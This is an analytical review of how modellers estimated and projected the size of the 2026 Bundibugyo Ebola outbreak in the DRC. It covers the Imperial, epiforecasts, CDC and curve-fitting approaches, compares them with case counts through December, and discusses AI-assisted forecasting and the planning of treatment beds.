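In *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) made two estimates from these fragments. The team came from Imperial College London, WHO and Congolese and Ugandan institutions.

One estimate used travel. Two people from Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak, had tested positive in Uganda. If infected people travel as often as everyone else, then

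$$\text{cases in the DRC} = \frac{\text{cases detected in Uganda}}{\text{daily chance of travel} \times \text{days from infection to detection}}$$

About 1,871 of Ituri's 4.4 million people crossed into Uganda each day, so each person had a 0.043% chance of crossing on a given day. Two exported cases therefore imply about 470 cases in Ituri if detection takes ten days from infection, or 235 if it takes 20. Because there were only two travellers, the 95% interval for the ten-day figure ran from 58 to 1,306. The estimate may also be too high, since both travellers were seeking medical care and sick people may cross the border more often than healthy ones.

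The other estimate worked backwards from deaths. Dividing deaths by the case fatality ratio (CFR) gives the number of cases whose outcome is known, but in a growing epidemic many people have fallen ill too recently to have died. McCabe and colleagues corrected for this with

$$C = \frac{D}{\text{CFR}}\left(1 + \frac{r}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where C is total cases, D is deaths and r is the daily growth rate. The values of α and β (4.42 and 0.388 per day) describe the delay from symptoms to death, which averaged 11.4 days in a 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak. If cases double every 14 days, the correction multiplies the total by 1.7. With 131 deaths and a fatality ratio of 33%, the estimate is about 680 cases. Other plausible growth rates and fatality ratios gave anything from 474 to 1,386.

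McCabe and colleagues concluded that there had been roughly 400 to 900 cases, and argued that the agreement between the two methods strengthened the evidence that many cases had gone undetected. That is weak support, because an interval from 58 to 1,306 would overlap with almost any estimate. The estimate from deaths was also unstable. Updating the earlier count of 88 deaths raised it by about half in two days, whereas an epidemic that doubles every 14 days grows by only 10% in that time.

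#### The epiforecasts model

By mid-June only one group was keeping its estimate of the outbreak's size up to date. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), gives that group's estimate for 13 June as between 2,321 and 8,011 infections, with 90% probability. Laboratories had confirmed 782 cases, so the estimate implies 3.0 to 10.2 infections per confirmed case.

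The method, which epiforecasts' *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026) describes, resembles the joint nowcasting models that researchers developed for COVID-19. The model works from infections to illnesses and deaths, and fits six series together:

- suspected cases and suspected deaths in the DRC
- confirmed cases and confirmed deaths in the DRC
- cases and deaths among people who had travelled to Uganda.

Each series has its own faults, so fitting them together limits the combinations of infections, fatality and ascertainment that can explain the data. Genetic differences between virus samples also limit how long ago the outbreak could have begun.

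Much uncertainty remained, with the estimated fatality ratio ranging from 28% to 61%. If 1,000 people had died and no more deaths were to follow, a ratio of 28% would imply about 3,600 infections and a ratio of 61% about 1,600. The suspected counts provided most of the information, but the authorities had stopped updating them earlier than the confirmed counts.

ECDC also cites an Imperial estimate for 16 May of only 1.2 to 2.4 infections per reported case. Imperial's ratio matches a comparison with the 336 suspected cases, while the epiforecasts ratio uses confirmed cases, so the difference between them doesn't mean that surveillance got worse over the next month. Dividing Imperial's 400 to 900 cases by the eight confirmed cases of 20 May would give a ratio of 50 to over 100.

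### How the CDC built its scenarios

Mooring and colleagues at the CDC started from deaths, adapting a branching-process model that the agency had used for a 2025 Marburg virus outbreak in Ethiopia. For each simulated outbreak, the program drew parameter values from ranges listed in a CDC supplement.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Basic reproduction number, R0 | Median 2.5 |
| Infection to first symptoms | 5.7 to 11.3 days |
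| First symptoms to recovery | About 10 days |
| First symptoms to death | 9 to 11.4 days |
| Share of infected people who die | 33% on average (95% range 19.5–48.1%) |
| First symptoms to isolation | 2 days on average |
| Transmission after isolation | None |

The fatality ratio came from the Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2007 and 2012. Much of the information about transmission came from other kinds of Ebola.

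The program kept a simulated outbreak only if its first death occurred by 24 April and it reached the assumed number of deaths by 24 May. The team collected 500 such outbreaks for each assumed total of 50, 100 and 200 deaths. They then projected each set to 22 August at four levels of isolation, from 20% to 95% of people with symptoms.

The table shows the results for 50 deaths.

| Patients isolated | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
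|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

The share of simulations that reached 10,000 cases fell from 85% at 20% isolation to 6% at 70% and 0% at 95%. Assuming 200 deaths instead of 50 raised the share at 70% isolation from 6% to 42%, because the outbreak was already larger when isolation began.

By selecting simulations on their death count, the modellers could estimate roughly when the outbreak had started, but learned almost nothing about how fast it was spreading. A fast outbreak that began in March and a slower one that began in January can both reach 50 deaths by 24 May. Mooring and colleagues report that R0 in the accepted simulations had a median of 2.51, nearly identical to the value they had put in, so the selection could not correct that value if it was wrong.

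The higher isolation levels were also unattainable as specified. Isolation in the model starts on 24 May, 12 days before the paper came out on 5 June. The country also had fewer than ten treatment beds at the start of the response, according to Global Issues' *100 days of Ebola and the race to stop the spread* (2026). The 70% scenario was still useful for showing the value of early isolation.

### ECDC's objections

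ECDC thought the CDC's model might overestimate infections. The model's median R0 of 2.51 was high compared with an estimate of 1.37 (95% interval 0.85–2.02) from an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak in the DRC. The difference affects how much isolation is enough. If isolated patients infect nobody, the effective reproduction number is R0 multiplied by the share of patients who are not isolated.

| Patients isolated | Re if R0 is 2.51 | Re if R0 is 1.37 |
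|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

About 60% of patients would have to be isolated for the epidemic to shrink with the CDC's R0, and 27% with the lower R0. The real requirements are somewhat higher because the model includes a delay before isolation.

It isn't clear that 1.37 was the better choice. The two previous Bundibugyo outbreaks had only 169 cases between them, and a virus that spreads slowly in one small outbreak may spread faster in a mining area with a mobile population. The epiforecasts estimate for the current epidemic, 1.29 to 3.06, includes both values. The CDC's results were sensitive to this choice. At 70% isolation and 50 initial deaths, 20% of simulations with an above-median R0 reached 2,000 deaths, and none of the others did.

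ECDC also objected that people in the model never become more careful, for example by avoiding contact with the sick. Mooring and colleagues listed this as a limitation. The same omission contributed to the excessive Ebola projections of 2014.

### The count on 22 August

On the last day of the CDC's projection, the DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. The model projected all cases, but laboratories had confirmed only some of them, so the outcome's resemblance to the 70% isolation scenario may be misleading.

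Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said in August that experts believed surveillance was detecting "only 30–40% of cases", Health Policy Watch reported. The table shows how the total changes with the assumed detection rate.

| Assumption | Total cases by 22 August |
|---|---|
| Laboratories confirmed every case | 5,514 |
| Every death was recorded, and a third of patients die | about 8,000 |
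| 40% detected | about 14,000 |
| 30% detected | about 18,000 |
| The epiforecasts ratio for June still applied | 17,000 to 56,000 |

The total based on deaths leaves out unreported deaths and people who had recently fallen ill and would die later. The June ratio is probably too high for August, because testing had expanded greatly.

Which isolation scenario appears to fit the outbreak better depends on which of these totals is used. In the CDC's simulations with 50 initial deaths, cases stayed below 10,000 in 15% of runs at 20% isolation and 94% of runs at 70% isolation, so a total below 10,000 would be about six times as probable at 70% isolation. Africa CDC's figure implies a total between 10,000 and 20,000, which occurred in 20% of runs at 20% isolation and 5% of runs at 70% isolation, so that total would be four times as probable at 20% isolation.

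Even an exact total would not show how fast the outbreak grew, because its size in May is also uncertain. Using the formula of McCabe and colleagues with a 14-day doubling time, 50 deaths imply about 260 cases on 24 May and 200 deaths imply about 1,000. To reach 16,000 cases by 22 August, the smaller outbreak would have to double about every 15 days and the larger one every 23 days. Confirmed cases can't show which rate is closer to the true one, because they doubled every 16 days on average if the calculation starts on 24 May, when laboratories were working through a backlog, and every 25 days if it starts on 13 June.

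### How many patients were isolated?

The CDC's scenarios differed only in the isolation rate, and nobody published a reliable figure for it. Asked on 5 June whether the rate was 20%, Pillai said the CDC could not give a percentage but that he believed it was towards the lower end of the scenarios. In mid-June, officials and aid workers described shortages of staff to find suspected cases, ambulances to carry them and materials to build isolation wards, according to Dawn's *Congo Ebola response strained a month after WHO declares international emergency* (2026).

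Health workers can only isolate patients they know about. If they detected 30–40% of cases, as Africa CDC's figure indicates, then probably no more than that share were isolated, apart from those isolated by their own families. A total of 14,000 to 18,000 cases would then fit reasonably well with the CDC's model, somewhere between its 20% and 50% isolation scenarios. But this doesn't independently confirm the model, because the total and the limit on isolation both come from the same detection figure. Higher detection would lower the total and allow more isolation, which would also fit the model.

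Late isolation also complicates the comparison. In the CDC's scenarios, patients enter isolation an average of two days after their first symptoms. Imperial College London's *How We Track an Epidemic in Real Time* (2026) puts the average delay from symptoms to a case report at about five days. Under the CDC's middle timing values, a patient isolated after two days has already caused about 8% of the infections they would cause without isolation, and one isolated after five days has caused about 40%. If half of patients enter isolation on day five, transmission falls by only about 30%, so the epidemic could behave more like the 20% scenario even when officials correctly report 50% isolation.

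Contact tracing data are also unclear. Africa CDC said in August that teams had traced about 16% of contacts, while Global Issues reported 84% for 18 August. The two figures may have different denominators. For example, if teams list 19 of a patient's 100 contacts and follow 16 of them, they have followed 84% of listed contacts but 16% of all contacts.

A proper test of the CDC's model would need the dates of first symptoms and isolation for a representative group of patients, including some whom surveillance missed. Modellers could then rerun the June simulations with the isolation that took place each week. An antibody survey in the affected areas could provide a total for infections that did not depend on who had sought a test.

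### From growth to a long plateau

The epidemic did not follow any of the simple curves. The table shows average weekly increases, calculated from WHO's reports of confirmed cases in the DRC.

| Period in 2026 | Confirmed cases at the end | Average new cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June to 30 July | 3,605 | 401 |
| 30 July to 12 August | 4,665 | 571 |
| 12 to 26 August | 5,794 | 565 |
| 26 August to 3 November | 10,668 | 494 |
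| 3 November to 2 December | 12,550 | 454 |

WHO attributed most of the August increase to the spread of the virus and part of it to better surveillance and testing. After August, weekly cases declined slowly. If surveillance detected a constant share of infections, each patient was infecting about one other person on average.

A branching process with constant isolation rarely produces a plateau like this, because if Re differs even slightly from 1, cases grow or decline over several months. One explanation is that people and health workers respond more strongly where cases are rising. Another is that the national total combines local epidemics at different stages. In late August, WHO AFRO reported that the virus was still spreading in the worst-hit parts of Ituri, spreading faster in some areas of Nord-Kivu and Haut-Uélé, and had reached places with no earlier cases.

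Limits on detection could also keep the number of confirmed cases from rising. By August, 19 laboratories could analyse more than 3,000 samples a day, and about 80 samples a day confirmed a new case, so laboratory capacity is unlikely to have been the limit. But a shortage of teams to find patients and collect samples could hold the count steady while infections rose.

As of 2 December, WHO reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces, with active transmission in 44 health zones. Deaths had risen from 18% of confirmed cases in early June to 49%. Part of that increase was predictable, because some patients already counted as cases in June would die later. Correcting for this delay, with cases doubling every 14 days, means multiplying 18% by 1.7, which gives about 30%, close to the ratio in earlier outbreaks. The rest of the increase may mean that the illness was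 deadlier than before, or that surveillance detected severe cases and deaths more readily than mild cases.

#### Curves that levelled off too soon

A preprint posted on 18 August projected confirmed cases six months ahead by extending the curve of past counts. It used data up to 14 July, when there were 2,073 cases, and gave three main projections for 14 January 2027.

| Assumption | Projection for 14 August | Projection for 14 January |
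|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2,535 | 2,624 |
| Gompertz curve | 3,031 | 3,942 |
| Constant 47.6 cases a day | 3,502 | 10,839 |

The real count on 12 August was 4,665, so all three one-month projections were too low. The epidemic had passed two of the six-month projections before the preprint appeared, and it passed the highest around 7 November. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a briefing from a group that compiles case records, gives 11,376 cases in the DRC a week later, two months before the projection's end date.

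The logistic and Gompertz curves both have a maximum, K, that cumulative cases can never exceed. The Gompertz curve, for example, follows

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{C}\right)$$

so growth stops as C approaches K. The fitted value of K was about 3,950. Growth had slowed between May and July, with the doubling time lengthening from 9 to 25 days, and the curve treated this as the approach of the end. The CDC's exponential projection for West Africa made the opposite error in 2014. In both cases the modellers chose a shape that early data could not confirm.

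In the preprint's own checks, the analysts fitted the Gompertz curve to data from four earlier dates, and it underestimated the 14 July count each time, by between 6% and 27%. They therefore described the results as conditional scenarios and said that the two lower ones were not upper limits. The statistical range of 3,519 to 4,668 around the Gompertz projection still made it look more precise than it was, because the range covered scatter around the curve but not the possibility that the curve was wrong.

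Press coverage of the CDC's scenarios was more careful than in some earlier epidemics. The headline *Ebola could top 10,000 cases by late August without stronger response* (Omollo, 2026) included the scenario's condition. But the article, published on 10 July, described growth over "the next three months" when only six weeks of the CDC's projection period remained, so readers also needed to know when that period had started.

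### Forecasts made during the epidemic

Few public forecasts had a recorded outcome. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 34 people predicted the number of deaths in Ituri that Africa CDC would report by 31 May. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) shows a community forecast of 187 and a result of 301. On a related question, the site's forecast was 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September, about a quarter of the actual number. Two questions about one epidemic are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but both forecasts were too low, so the tendency to overestimate Ebola in 2014 does not hold for every outbreak.

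The epiforecasts project makes a much better test possible. Its program forecasts each surveillance series one week ahead, and every update saves a public copy of the results and the data behind them, with 47 tagged versions by early June. So anyone can score those forecasts later without accidentally using revised data.

Scoring them fairly would still take care, because the official record has gaps and sudden jumps. Global.health found that the health-zone figures for Ituri in one July report added up to 1,706 cases, but the same report's provincial total was 1,772. About a week and a half later, the national count jumped when officials merged provincial databases. Reports for 28 and 29 July never appeared. A forecast could describe transmission accurately that week and still score badly, unless the scorer separated new illnesses from corrections to old records.

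#### Two uses of AI

A language model drafted the code and analysis for the epiforecasts work but did not do the forecasting itself. The named researchers reviewed and revised its drafts. This may have helped a small team publish a complex forecasting model within days, but it is not evidence of that model's accuracy, which researchers can check from the saved forecasts in the usual way.

A Google system automated more of the forecasting. Given a written request, it uses language models to find relevant data and select tools, then builds and compares prediction models. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the spread of the epidemic between May and July. Each week, the system ranked the DRC's 519 health zones by their risk of a first case, using case records, population, roads, climate and a Google model of how communities differ.

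Over five weekly forecasts, 18 zones had their first cases, and 15 of them (83%) were in the system's top ten for that week. The success rate was about 73% for a published statistical model and roughly 2% for choosing ten unaffected zones at random. The system is clearly much better than chance, but it and the statistical model may be equally good, because the difference between them is about two zones and the 95% interval for the system's success rate runs from 61% to 94%.

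The measure does not count false alarms. Five lists of ten contain 50 places, of which 15 were correct for the week in question. Such lists are useful for deciding where to send a surveillance team or test kits, but less useful for deciding where to build a treatment centre, which also requires an estimate of how many people will fall ill. The system depends on zone-level reports, which were missing from the official bulletins for several days in August. Neither of these uses of AI was a test of a forecasting model trained on synthetic outbreaks, such as Mantis.

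### Planning treatment beds

Bed capacity grew quickly from almost nothing. UN News (2026) reported about 900 beds in early August, and Global Issues reported more than 1,300 later that month. In September, WHO estimated that the response needed 3,000 beds, which also implied a large increase in staff. At three health workers per bed, that many beds would require about 9,000 people, according to Polity (2026).

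Such a target depends on how many cases are missed. In August, laboratories confirmed about 80 cases a day. If each patient occupies a bed for ten days, confirmed patients alone need about 800 beds, well within capacity. If those cases were 30–40% of the total, isolating everyone would take 2,000 to 2,700 beds. WHO may have calculated its figure of 3,000 differently, but a planner who relied on confirmed cases would have thought the country had enough beds in August.

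People who turn out not to have Ebola also need isolation beds while they wait for a test result. Imperial College London and the DRC's national biomedical research institute, INRB, built a planning tool that accounts for this. The tool estimates reporting delays from individual patient records, corrects recent counts, calculates the growth rate, and projects cases over the following weeks and the beds needed for them in each area. The team ran it with different lengths of stay for patients who later test negative, and the results informed discussions about how to use the available tests and isolation beds.

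If 240 people a day enter isolation and later test negative, they occupy 960 beds when results take four days and 240 when results take one. Faster testing would then free 720 beds, about half of the country's capacity in September, without any construction. This is one of the more dependable uses of a projection in this epidemic because it depends on current admissions and on delays that managers can measure, not on a forecast of the epidemic's final size.

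Extra beds reduce transmission only if patients use them. According to WHO, 335 of the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and 3 November occurred in communities and 177 in treatment centres. Suppose 250 people fall ill each day and only 40% of them go to a treatment centre, where they stay for ten days. They would fill 1,000 of 1,400 beds and leave 400 empty, although isolating everyone who fell ill would take 2,500. A manager who looked only at occupancy might then close beds. Counts of deaths outside treatment centres would help the manager tell whether the epidemic was shrinking or patients were staying away.
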